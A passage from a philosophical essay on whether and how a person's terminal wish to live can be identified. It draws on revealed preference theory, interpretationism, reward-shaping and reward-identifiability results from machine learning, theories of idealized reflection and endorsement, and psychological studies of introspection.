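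A terminal wish to live would be one of these general desires. The options in the ranking are whole futures, and we can't tell from the number attached to a future what makes it attractive. Thoma gives the example of a child who swaps one picture card for another. Even if we list everything the child noticed about the new card, we can't tell from the swap whether the child took it because of a particular feature or in spite of it.

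As with the wheelchair trade-off, a woman who gave survival no weight but valued the contents of each year more than Beth does could make exactly the same choices. To tell the two apart, we would need a separate measure of how much each woman values those contents, or to see what each would choose in a case like Limbo Man's.

Most people never face such a choice, and it isn't clear what a revealed preference theorist should say about them. Beck imagines watching Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit everything we saw but fail on the next day with a meeting. If preferences are patterns in actual choices, two women who never have to decide about an empty year can't differ in whether they would want it. They can differ if preferences include the choices people would make, but asking them might not reveal how. Thoma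 cites evidence that people typically construct detailed preferences on the spot when researchers ask for them.

Changes of mind are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a patient signs a form refusing a ventilator and asks for one a month later. She may be inconsistent, or she may have learned what breathlessness is like. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) study experiments that ask people to choose in advance and again later. They show that, for a common class of preferences, very few results can rule out the possibility that a person was consistent and learned something between the two choices.

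Aronowitz also points out that revealed preference theory takes for granted which options a person is choosing between, so it is of little use when the person must divide up the possibilities for herself. A woman planning her retirement, for example, doesn't start with a list of futures labelled by date of death.

### The best overall interpretation

Interpretationists use evidence beyond a person's choices. They hold that she has whatever values the best overall interpretation attributes to her. Such an interpretation also covers her beliefs and the meanings of her words. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett gave different accounts of what makes an interpretation best.

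Davidson argued in the 1970s that an interpreter must work out beliefs, desires and meanings together, because any one piece of behaviour fits many combinations of them. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the person is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. If the woman with the weedkiller asked for lemonade and poured some for her children, it is far more charitable to think that she mistook the weedkiller for lemonade than that she wanted them all to die and used "lemonade" to mean poison.

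Davidson's principle of charity also helps a little with Limbo Man, who might take the coma because he wants the delay or because he hopes for a longer life. If he says he expects nothing from medical research, an interpreter should normally believe him. But if he says he isn't sure, both interpretations make him consistent and sensible, and the principle doesn't favour either.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis considered the similar problem of how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis thought of decision theory as a tidied-up version of everyday psychology, and in a passage Thoma quotes, he called it "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". He therefore required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. He also extended charity to desires, so we should interpret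 Karl as wanting roughly what we would have wanted if we had lived his life.

That requirement rules out many strange interpretations, but whether it favours attributing a wish like Beth's to someone depends on who "we" are. If most people have some terminal wish to live, charity favours attributing one to Karl, but if most are like Anna, it favours attributing hopes and plans to him instead. We can't find out which kind of people we are by interpreting one another, because we would already need the answer for each interpretation.

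In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are real to the extent that attributing them lets us describe and predict behaviour much more briefly than by listing every movement. This resembles Wentworth and Lorell's criterion, except that theirs involves compressing reward signals rather than behaviour. Dennett accepted that a brief description will contain errors, and that interpreters may reasonably differ over how many to tolerate.

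Suppose a woman has made 200 decisions that affected her chance of dying. One interpreter says she wants only the good things in life, which fits 180 of the decisions, and puts the other 20 down to carelessness. Another says she also wants to survive, but that this desire fades when she is tired. This fits 190 decisions but takes longer to state. The interpreters may even disagree about what she will do next. Dennett thought that in such a case both could be describing a real pattern, and that there might be no deeper fact about which of them had found her true desires.

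All three philosophers rule out absurd interpretations better than revealed preference theory does, but none of their constraints clearly rules out either Anna's values or Beth's as an interpretation of an ordinary person. Two formal results from machine learning research show how serious the problem is.

### A penalty for dying that changes nothing

These machines move from one state to another, receive a reward at each step, and act to collect as much reward as they can over time. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. A policy is a rule that gives the machine's action in every state.

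Programmers sometimes add extra rewards to speed up learning, which can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated cyclist whose programmers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that never has such side effects. The programmer assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and, whenever the machine moves from s to s′, adds

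γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The policies that were best before are still best, and no others become best. If the machine moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving only −Φ(s₀) in the long run. This term depends only on where the machine starts, so nothing the machine does can change the total.

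Let Φ be 10 while an agent is alive and 0 once she is dead, let each step be a year, and let γ be 0.9. Each year she survives adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and dying adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The discounted total is the same whenever she dies, even though the penalty for dying is ten times the penalty for surviving a year and looks like a strong aversion to death.

| Year of death | Total for the years survived | Dying | Total |
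|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −1 | −9 | −10 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −8.1 | −10 |
| 10 | −6.13 | −3.87 | −10 |
| Never | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The penalty for dying would alone give her a reason to put death off, since delay shrinks it from −10 to −9 and then to −8.1. The penalty for each year of life exactly cancels that reason. So an explicit penalty for dying need not change any of the best choices, and finding one among an agent's rewards wouldn't show that that agent has any more reason to stay alive than an agent without it.

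The same arithmetic shows that two different attitudes to death can lead to the same choices. Suppose one woman gets a reward of 1 for each year she lives through and nothing for dying, while another gets nothing for living and −10 for dying. If both die in the third year, the first woman's total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the second's is −10 × 0.81 = −8.1, a difference of 10. The difference is 10 whichever year they die in, so they rank every course of action in the same order. No choice that either had reason to make would show whether she was rewarded for living or penalised for dying.

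Watching them learn might not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that instead starts with higher estimates of the states where Φ is high. For a broad class of ways of choosing actions, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable at every stage. An inborn penalty for dying, balanced by a penalty for living, could therefore produce exactly the same behaviour as an inborn expectation that being alive is good.

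However, behaviour can still reveal some terminal wishes to live. Beth's k adds 10 for each year she survives and nothing offsets this, so it can change which choice is best, as it does in the slightly bad year. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards that doesn't have their form, other than multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, can alter the best policy in some environment. If we knew that Beth chose perfectly, and knew what she believed and what the contents of her years were worth to her, we could find her k by offering her the right choices.

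Much depends on the assumption that she chooses perfectly, because we can't work out what an agent values from what she does without knowing how she chooses. As Klassen notes, the extra rewards lower the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so agents who plan ahead but sometimes settle for the second-best policy are unaffected too. But an agent who looked only at her next reward would compare −1 for surviving with −10 for dying, and would do a great deal to stay alive.

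### Values and ways of choosing

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R represents what she values, and the planner p represents how she turns values into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy π, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knows the whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, can work out p and R.

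The observer can't, because for any reward function at all there is some planner that turns it into her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit every agent perfectly:

- She values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless of what she values.
- She values doing exactly what she does in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
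- She hates doing exactly what she does in each situation, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They also show that any reasonable pair has an opposite. If we reverse all of an agent's values and make her planner pursue the opposite of whatever she values, her behaviour stays the same. Death is worth 0 to Beth's opposite, as it is to Beth, but the opposite loves agony, hates good years, and always picks the option she values less.

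| Contents of the year | Living through it, for Beth | Living through it, for her opposite | What both choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | −60 | Life |
| Slightly bad | 5 | −5 | Life |
| Agony | −70 | 70 | Death |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest pair that fits won't rule out these contrived pairs in favour of the sensible one. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Suppose the shortest program for Beth's behaviour takes 1,000 bits. Running the planner on the values in any pair that fits produces her behaviour, so no such pair can take much less than 1,000 bits. The pair with no values needs little more than the program for her behaviour, and might take 1,010. If the sensible pair takes 1,200 bits, its opposite needs only two extra minus signs, and might take 1,205.

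As with Wentworth and Lorell's criterion, the lengths depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude languages rigged to favour the sensible pair by requiring that short programs can convert one pair into another, though how short is a matter of judgement. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They believe this mainly because a sensible account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even without the conjecture, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

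The threat to Beth's k comes from a much more ordinary pair. Suppose Anna still gives survival no weight, but whenever she decides whether to go on living, she overestimates by 10 how good the next year will be. She treats a good year as worth 60 instead of 50, a slightly bad one as 5 instead of −5, and agony as −70 instead of −80. She then chooses exactly as Beth does in every case, even though the extra 10 is a mistake for Anna and a terminal value for Beth. The example isn't contrived, since Benatar thinks that nearly everyone overrates life in some such way.

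A similar ambiguity arises when someone's behaviour changes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an outside influence, such as a drug or propaganda, that makes a person act differently. We could say that she has new values and pursues them competently, or that she has the same values and no longer acts on them. If a patient starts refusing food after a new prescription, doctors will probably say that her values haven't changed, but both explanations fit everything she does.

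Anyone who has to act on another person's behalf needs to know which account of that person's values is right. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a helper has no idea which reward function matches those values, anything she does could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Adding assumptions, brains and choices

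People often agree when they judge one another's values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions that we didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as roughly rational. If someone forgets to take her heart pills, for example, we assume that she wanted to take them.

The weak assumption that people choose what they value more often than what they hate is enough to rule out Beth's opposite. Interpretationists can say that this is part of what it means to have values, so an agent who reliably avoided everything she supposedly wanted wouldn't really want it. That is plausible, but the assumption doesn't distinguish Beth from the biased Anna, who also acts fairly sensibly. To distinguish them, we need an assumption about which errors people make when they think about death, and people disagree about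 such details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Another reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and has to decide whether to match a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. She will match the bet if she wants to win and trusts her cards, but also if she wants to lose and trusts Bob's confidence. Reading the procedure she follows could settle which she wants, because it would show what evidence she uses to estimate her chances and whether she bets when they are good or when they are bad.

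In the same way, a biased Anna and a Beth might carry out different calculations. Anna's could use a forecast of the coming year that is too high, and Beth's an accurate forecast with something added for survival. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that we can read Alice's procedure only because its parts have helpful names like "cards". Nobody has labelled the states of a human brain, and deciding that one is a forecast and another a value requires the kind of interpretation we were trying to avoid. The reply is still the most promising of the three, because it uses facts beyond behaviour.

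Researchers have also hoped to remove the ambiguity by watching an agent in many different situations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general framework for studying how much each source of data can reveal about an agent's rewards, and cites earlier findings that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. This works well if we already know how the agent chooses. If Beth were perfectly rational and chose to live through a slightly bad year whose contents we knew to be worth −5 to her, we could tell that she valued survival terminally. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observations would add nothing, and the biased Anna would still behave the same way as Beth.

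*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* emphasises that whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how we want to use the answer. A nurse who only has to predict whether a patient will accept treatment doesn't need to distinguish Beth from the biased Anna, but a doctor deciding whether to correct the patient's expectations does.

### From "we can't tell" to "there is no answer"

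None of this shows that there is no fact about what Beth values. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves write of a "true decomposition" that the observer can't identify. To get from their result to the conclusion that there is nothing to identify, one needs another premise:

1. Beth's behaviour, including everything she would do in other situations, fits two accounts equally well. In one she terminally values survival, and in the other she doesn't.
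2. Nothing except her behaviour could make one of these accounts true and the other false.
3. So there is no fact about whether she terminally values survival.

Her past choices alone would not establish step 1, since choices she hasn't yet faced might distinguish the accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann's result avoids this problem because it covers all the choices she would ever make. But someone can accept this result and still reject step 2. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences, like electrons, are real but can't be observed directly. If they are right, Beth and the biased Anna may differ even if nobody could discover it from what they do, just as the lost climber may be dead even if nobody ever finds her.

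The modern defence of revealed preference doesn't supply step 2 either. Thoma treats preferences as patterns of choice only within economists' models. She regards a liking for the taste of coffee as a real state of mind that explains choices, and a terminal wish to live would presumably be another. Dennett comes much closer to accepting step 2. Lewis would have counted all the physical facts about Beth, including those about her brain, so for him the question of indeterminacy would arise only if the two accounts fitted her brain equally well. Even then he would have resisted, since he wrote that a proof that two perfect but different interpretations met all the known constraints would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He gave little argument for this, and it reads more like a statement of faith.

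Davidson accepted some indeterminacy but thought it harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. His comparison suits the woman who gains 1 for each year of life and the woman who loses 10 by dying. Perhaps "she loves life" and "she hates death" describe the same attitude, and there is no further fact about which is correct. But the comparison doesn't suit Beth and the biased Anna. If Anna's description is right, the woman makes a mistake whenever she chooses to live through a slightly bad year, and a friend who corrected her forecast would help her. If Beth's is right, she makes no mistake. Anyone who accepts step 2 has to say that, once her behaviour is fixed, there is no fact about whether she is making a mistake, which is much harder to believe than that a temperature has no single correct number.

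## Can reflection or commitment settle what a person values terminally?

Beth and the biased Anna make the same choices, but the 10 that each adds to a year of life is a terminal value for Beth and a mistake for Anna. An obvious test would be to let each woman think about it. The 10 would be a mistake if she dropped it once she understood what she was doing, and one of her values if she kept it. Some philosophers hold that a person's values are whatever she would want after thinking in the right way. Others hold that she partly makes her values, by endorsing some of her desires or committing herself to them.

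Suppose a man called Owen dreads annihilation. He isn't much troubled by the pain of dying or the thought of what he will miss, but he would take Limbo Man's coma just to put off the end. Then he reads Epicurus, and the dread goes. If someone offered him the coma now, he would be indifferent. He may have lost a terminal value, discovered that he never had it, or decided against it.

### What he would want under ideal conditions

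David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989) defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing a thing to be wanting to want it, because an addict can want a drug while wishing that he didn't. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can. Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan, 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*).

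Lewis defined what is valuable, not what a person currently values. To apply his definition to Owen, we have to treat what Owen would want to want under ideal conditions as his real values, and his present wants as a fallible guide to them. People often talk this way, as when they say a man who chased promotion for years never really wanted it.

On this view, it is hard to lose a terminal value by reading a book. Whether Owen terminally values avoiding annihilation depends on what he would want to want if he imagined it fully, and that was already true of him before he read Epicurus. If he would be calm, he never had the value, and the book helped him discover this. If he would still mind, he still has the value and has only stopped feeling it. He could lose it only if reading Epicurus changed what he would want after ideal reflection, as a brain injury might.

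It therefore matters how the book affected Owen. Perhaps he dreaded only loneliness, because he pictured himself lying alone in the dark, and Epicurus corrected that mistake. But Epicurus also told his reader to get used to the thought that death is nothing. If Owen repeated the sentence every night until it stopped bothering him, he may have come to imagine annihilation less vividly, which would take him further from Lewis's ideal conditions.

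Peter Railton proposed a related test in 1986. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Similarly, a fully informed Owen might want the real one to be free of the dread, but simply because it spoils his evenings. That reason for getting rid of the feeling has no bearing on whether he wants to avoid annihilation for its own sake. Lewis's test has the same weakness unless we add that the person must want the desire because of what it is a desire for.

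Smith (1989) thinks we expect ideal reflection to lead everyone to share some concerns but not others. He takes up Philippa Foot's example of the people who defended Leningrad during the siege. They could have listed the things they loved about the city, but they would have loved Berlin if they had grown up there, and this didn't worry them. Smith calls such a love something to explain rather than to justify. He argues that concern for justice is different because we look for reasons that would convince any rational creature to share it, and we would panic if we concluded that it was just a result of our upbringing.

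Owen's wish seems closer to the love of Leningrad. He wants his own consciousness to continue and can't give a stranger any reason to share that preference. So he could lose the wish without correcting a mistake, just as someone who moved from Leningrad to Berlin might come to love Berlin.

### Whether he stands behind it

Harry Frankfurt's theory relies on attitudes that a person actually has. In 1971 he compared two addicts who both crave a drug. One is happy for the craving to move him, while the other wants it to fail and feels it as an outside force. Frankfurt also imagined a creature, which he called a wanton, that acts on whatever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is. In later work he argued that a person makes a desire fully his own by endorsing it wholeheartedly.

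The wish to live can be as unwelcome as a craving. In a passage that *C. S. Lewis Daily* (2025) reprints, C. S. Lewis considers a pessimist who thinks life isn't worth preserving but tries to save himself from danger like everyone else. Lewis argues that this doesn't prove the pessimist insincere, because a man who knows that whisky is bad for him may still reach for the bottle. Life, he says, may be "as habit-forming as cocaine". By contrast, the Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno wrote in *The Tragic Sense of Life* that he did not want to die and did not want to want to die.

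On Frankfurt's account, if Owen was like the pessimist, avoiding annihilation was never one of his values, and Epicurus freed him from an unwelcome urge. If he was like Unamuno, he had a terminal value and lost it. He may also have read Epicurus to cure his dread, in which case he had turned against it before he started reading. If he was a wanton, he had no stance toward the dread to lose, however strong it was.

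Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own view. If Owen dreads annihilation and wishes he didn't, the wish might be the desire that isn't his own, picked up from friends who think it childish to fear death. Frankfurt eventually answered that an endorsement is wholehearted when the person is satisfied with it and has no interest in changing it. But Owen might be satisfied because he is depressed, or because he has stopped thinking about it, and neither would make indifference to death his considered position.

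Michael Bratman relies instead on policies, which are standing intentions, included in a person's plans, about what to count as a reason when deliberating. For Bratman, valuing something is roughly having a policy of giving it weight. Policies organize a person's life over years, so he thinks they represent her position better than a passing wish can. On this account, Owen's loss of dread doesn't show that his values have changed. He still terminally values avoiding annihilation if he treats a later death as a point in favour of a job or a treatment, apart from anything the extra time would bring. He has decided against that value if he resolves to stop counting a later death as a reason in itself.

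Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that a person who asks herself what she wants usually thinks about the thing and makes up her mind, rather than looking for a fact about herself. When Owen asks whether he wants to avoid annihilation, his answer is the conclusion he reaches by thinking about annihilation. If Epicurus convinces him that there is nothing to avoid, he has changed his mind, and his earlier wish was as real as any opinion that someone later gives up. This account fits attitudes that people hold for reasons, but it fits Owen less well if he wanted to avoid annihilation for no further reason, because Owen then had no reasons for Epicurus to refute.

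### Choosing a final end

Bratman and Frankfurt both allow people some say in what they value, but on the usual account of rationality, reason can only find means to the ends a person already has. Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that someone can rationally choose a final end. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which. She decides to become a surgeon in order to have a career, but comes to value the work for its own sake. A person's reason for choosing an end can therefore differ from their reason for pursuing it. Schmidtz calls an aim like settling on a career a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because people achieve it by giving birth to other ends.

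Owen could also make the reverse choice. For the sake of his evenings, he might give up his wish to survive, even though he had never wanted to survive in order to have them.

Schmidtz gives survival a special role. Most of us never chose to want it, but he thinks that a bare wish to survive will decay unless we find something to live for, and that we don't want it to decay. Ulysses ties himself to the mast because he expects the Sirens to destroy his desire to survive. If he expected them to destroy his desire for broccoli instead, he would plan to eat something else. Smith, by contrast, says he would readily give up his dislike of people who constantly grin if someone gave him a method and a motive. So a person may protect their wish to live even if it is as hard to justify to a stranger as a love of Leningrad.

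The wish to survive gives a person a reason to acquire other ends, such as a career or a marriage, so that she has something to live for. Those ends then give her a reason to survive, because she must survive to pursue them, and having something to live for helps her do so. Schmidtz describes this as a closed loop in which each link has a justification, so she need not take any end as simply given. He compares the original wish to a launching pad, which is no longer needed once the rocket has left it.

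This reverses the story of Allport's sailor, because here an end becomes a means. But Schmidtz doesn't show that people stop wanting survival for its own sake. He accepts that someone can pursue a thing both for its own sake and for what it leads to, so a woman who acquires a career and a family may be adding new reasons to her old wish to survive. In the earlier table's terms, c rises and k can stay the same. Frankfurt thought something like this was normal. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2006), he argued that Williams had the order backwards, and that people want projects because they mean to go on living.

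The loop of justification is also easy to complete. A man who lives to count blades of grass, and counts them because it gives him something to live for, can justify both living and counting too. Schmidtz could still criticise him if another pursuit would give him more to live for.

### Different paths, different endings

By choosing surgery, Schmidtz's Kate becomes the kind of person who loves it, so she might have loved something else just as much if she had chosen differently. This possibility is awkward for the view that ideal reflection fixes a person's values. Carlsmith was once inclined to accept that view, and he explains in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) why he came to doubt it.

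Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, with a slot in its program that holds the instruction to maximise paperclips. Engineers could make Clippy cleverer and check the slot to make sure its goal hadn't changed. But if they can read the slot, they don't need to ask what a cleverer Clippy would want. Carlsmith assumes that human beings have no such slot, which is why some philosophers turn to ideal reflection. Without a slot, though, nobody can check whether the reflection has preserved a person's values or replaced them. In another of his examples, a novel with no false statements or errors of logic regularly turns altruists into egoists. We could call this brainwashing or a revelation, but anyone who had read the novel would call it a revelation.

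The order of reading may matter too. Philip Larkin's poem "Aubade" (1977) is about lying awake at four in the morning, thinking of death. Larkin dismisses the argument that nobody should fear what they will not feel, because feeling nothing is exactly what Larkin fears. A milder Owen might start with a k of 10. If reading Epicurus halved it and reading Larkin added 4, he would end at 9 if he read Epicurus first and at 7 if he read Larkin first.

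| Order | k at the start | After the first book | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurus, then Larkin | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Larkin, then Epicurus | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Either way, he has read the same two works and knows the same things. But if the contents of the coming year are worth −8 to him, then reading them in the first order leaves him wanting to live through it, since −8 + 9 = 1, and reading them in the second leaves him preferring to die, since −8 + 7 = −1. If he keeps alternating between the two works, the effect of the starting order fades, but his k ends up swinging between about 8 after each reading of Larkin and about 4 after each reading of Epicurus.

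Treating one procedure as ideal may not settle what a person values terminally. Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive candidate, and it would correct mistakes like picturing death as being alone in the dark. But if a person can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone, as Hume thought, knowing every fact won't be enough. A mind that knew everything might also be too strange to consult. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light and can't explain their appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith.

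Any condition we add to full information is likely to favour one side. Many philosophers, for example, recommend reflecting when calm. Owen might well side with Epicurus on a sunny afternoon and with Larkin at four in the morning. Someone who says the afternoon is the better time to judge may be relying on the attitude to death that the procedure was supposed to settle.

Letting Owen choose the procedure himself may not help, because he may be as divided about how to reflect as he is about death. Telling him to use his preferred method would then be like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it. Asking which procedure he would choose after ideal reflection is circular. It also rules out very little, because a calm Owen will approve of the reading that calmed him, and a frightened Owen will think that Larkin showed him the truth. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster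 who finds chess supremely important partly because his devotion to it has withered his capacity to care about anything else. His satisfaction with his choice is poor evidence that he chose well.

### Living with more than one ending

Carlsmith considers the hope that the paths will eventually meet, but even if they don't, they may share part of the answer. He thinks it unlikely that many of his ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now. The milder Owen's k stays above 4 however often he alternates between the two works, so he gives survival some weight of its own on every path. That answers whether he has a terminal wish to live, though not how strong the wish is. Paths won't always have this much in common. If Epicurus always brought k down to 0, as he seems to have done for the original Owen, some paths would end with such a wish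 and others without it.

Carlsmith prefers to treat reflection partly as a choice. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. What someone would want under various conditions is useful advice, but they still have to decide which advice to take. By the same reasoning, Owen can look at the calm man and the frightened man he might become and choose which to be.

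Such a choice may seem arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out why it isn't. Schmidtz offers some help by pointing out that someone who needs a car and can't tell which is best does better to pick one than to deliberate indefinitely, and that someone who can't rank two careers may do well to pick one and grow into it. He also accepts Frankfurt's point that nobody can consider what to care about unless she already cares about something, so anyone making such a choice has some existing concerns to start from. But growing into an end takes time. Owen can decide today to give survival weight in his plans, but he can't make himself mind annihilation by deciding to.

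If choices of this kind create values, there was no answer before he chose. We might accept that as ordinary vagueness. Some men are clearly bald although nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, and a person's values may likewise be clear in some respects and unsettled in others.

### Change or indeterminacy?

A person's present values can be settled even if she could end up with different ones. A woman who grew up in Leningrad would have loved Berlin if her parents had moved there, and she may yet come to love it, but there is no doubt which city she loves now. If Owen's wish is a present state of his brain, something he now endorses, or a policy he now follows, the effects of Epicurus and Larkin show only how the wish would change.

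Path dependence makes his present values indeterminate only if all of the following are true:

1. What he values now depends on where ideal reflection would take him.
2. More than one path counts as ideal. A path on which he misunderstands Epicurus, or reads him with a fever, doesn't qualify.
3. The ideal paths end in different places.
4. Nothing about him now, such as a settled view of how to think about death, favours one of these paths over the others.

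Even then, his values are indeterminate only where the endings differ. For the milder Owen, that is only the size of k.

On Frankfurt's and Bratman's theories, indeterminacy comes from Owen's present state. He may be divided about his dread, or may never have taken a position on it. Either could be true even if he would reach the same conclusion however he reflected. Someone with a firm policy could have determinate values even if different ways of reflecting would lead him to different conclusions.

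The original Owen may have the wish on some paths and not on others. If all four conditions were true of him, then even on the night before he read Epicurus there was no fact about whether he terminally valued avoiding annihilation. There would also be no fact about whether reading the book made him lose a value or discover that he had never had it. That is hard to believe of a man who was lying awake in dread that night, and anyone who can't believe it has a reason to reject the first condition.

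## Can people find out their terminal values by introspection?

Owen could report several things about the night he lay awake, and some are easier to know than others. He could report a feeling, such as a jolt of dread when he pictured the end of his conscious life. He could explain something he did, for example by saying that he booked a check-up because he was afraid of dying. Or he could say that he wanted to avoid annihilation for its own sake.

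Calling Owen's wish to avoid death terminal implies that it doesn't depend on his other motives, so he would still have it if he had no other reason for it. A runner can feel an ache in her knee, but she can't feel whether it would have ached if she had stayed at home. Similarly, Owen can feel dread, but he has to work out whether he would still feel it without everything else he associates with death.

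*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes a similar point about moral beliefs. Someone may want to ban guns to save lives, but "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" don't feel different to her the way seeing and hearing do. People probably also don't store a full history of how they came to value things.

People's values can also differ from their feelings. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* points out that when people say "I thought I wanted that", they are reporting a mistaken belief about their values, not just an urge that has passed. A person with a stored belief that health is valuable may also think better of a food on hearing that it is healthy, without feeling anything.

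Owen might instead notice that he can't say why he minds annihilation. He may mind it for its own sake, or he may have reasons he can't name. Psychologists have found that people often overlook what influenced them and confidently cite things that didn't.

### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it mattered when asked. Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, such as a stocking's knit rather than its place on a table, much as they would explain a stranger's choice.

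Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea. They had women read a file about a job applicant and judge how likable, intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she was. They varied five details in the file, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. They asked the women how each detail had affected their judgements, and asked people who had not seen the file to guess. In this table, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

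| Judgement | Match between readers' reports and the real effects | Match between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the outsiders were right about intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories, and that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

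The study is weaker than it looks in the table. Each correlation covers only five details and uses answers averaged across all readers, which could hide a reader who knew exactly what had swayed her. Critics who reanalysed the results argued that readers did have some access to their own reasoning.

The theory still suggests a problem for reports about death. The common-sense explanation of why people want to live is that they have children, work and pleasures to live for. Anna and Beth would probably both give this explanation, and a stranger would give it for them. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a lot about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. So Beth could know that she badly wants to live and still be wrong about why.

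The best recent evidence for introspection comes from a version of the same test. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. The options differed in nine features, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Afterwards people reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the feature weights that best fitted their choices.

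The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many people had considered only one feature of the homes, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Other participants, who saw all of a person's choices and could earn money for accuracy, identified her weights less accurately than she did. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't infer from watching them.

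But someone who knows how much a large kitchen matters to her may not know whether she wants it for cooking or for its own sake. Beth could report exactly how much a good year is worth to her and still not know how much of that is k. Morris and colleagues also varied each feature separately over many choices, but in ordinary life survival hardly ever varies separately from other features.

### Defending a choice one did not make

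Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to separate people's choices from their explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly switched the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

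Participants noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% including those they said afterwards they had noticed. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, so it can't have been their reason. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

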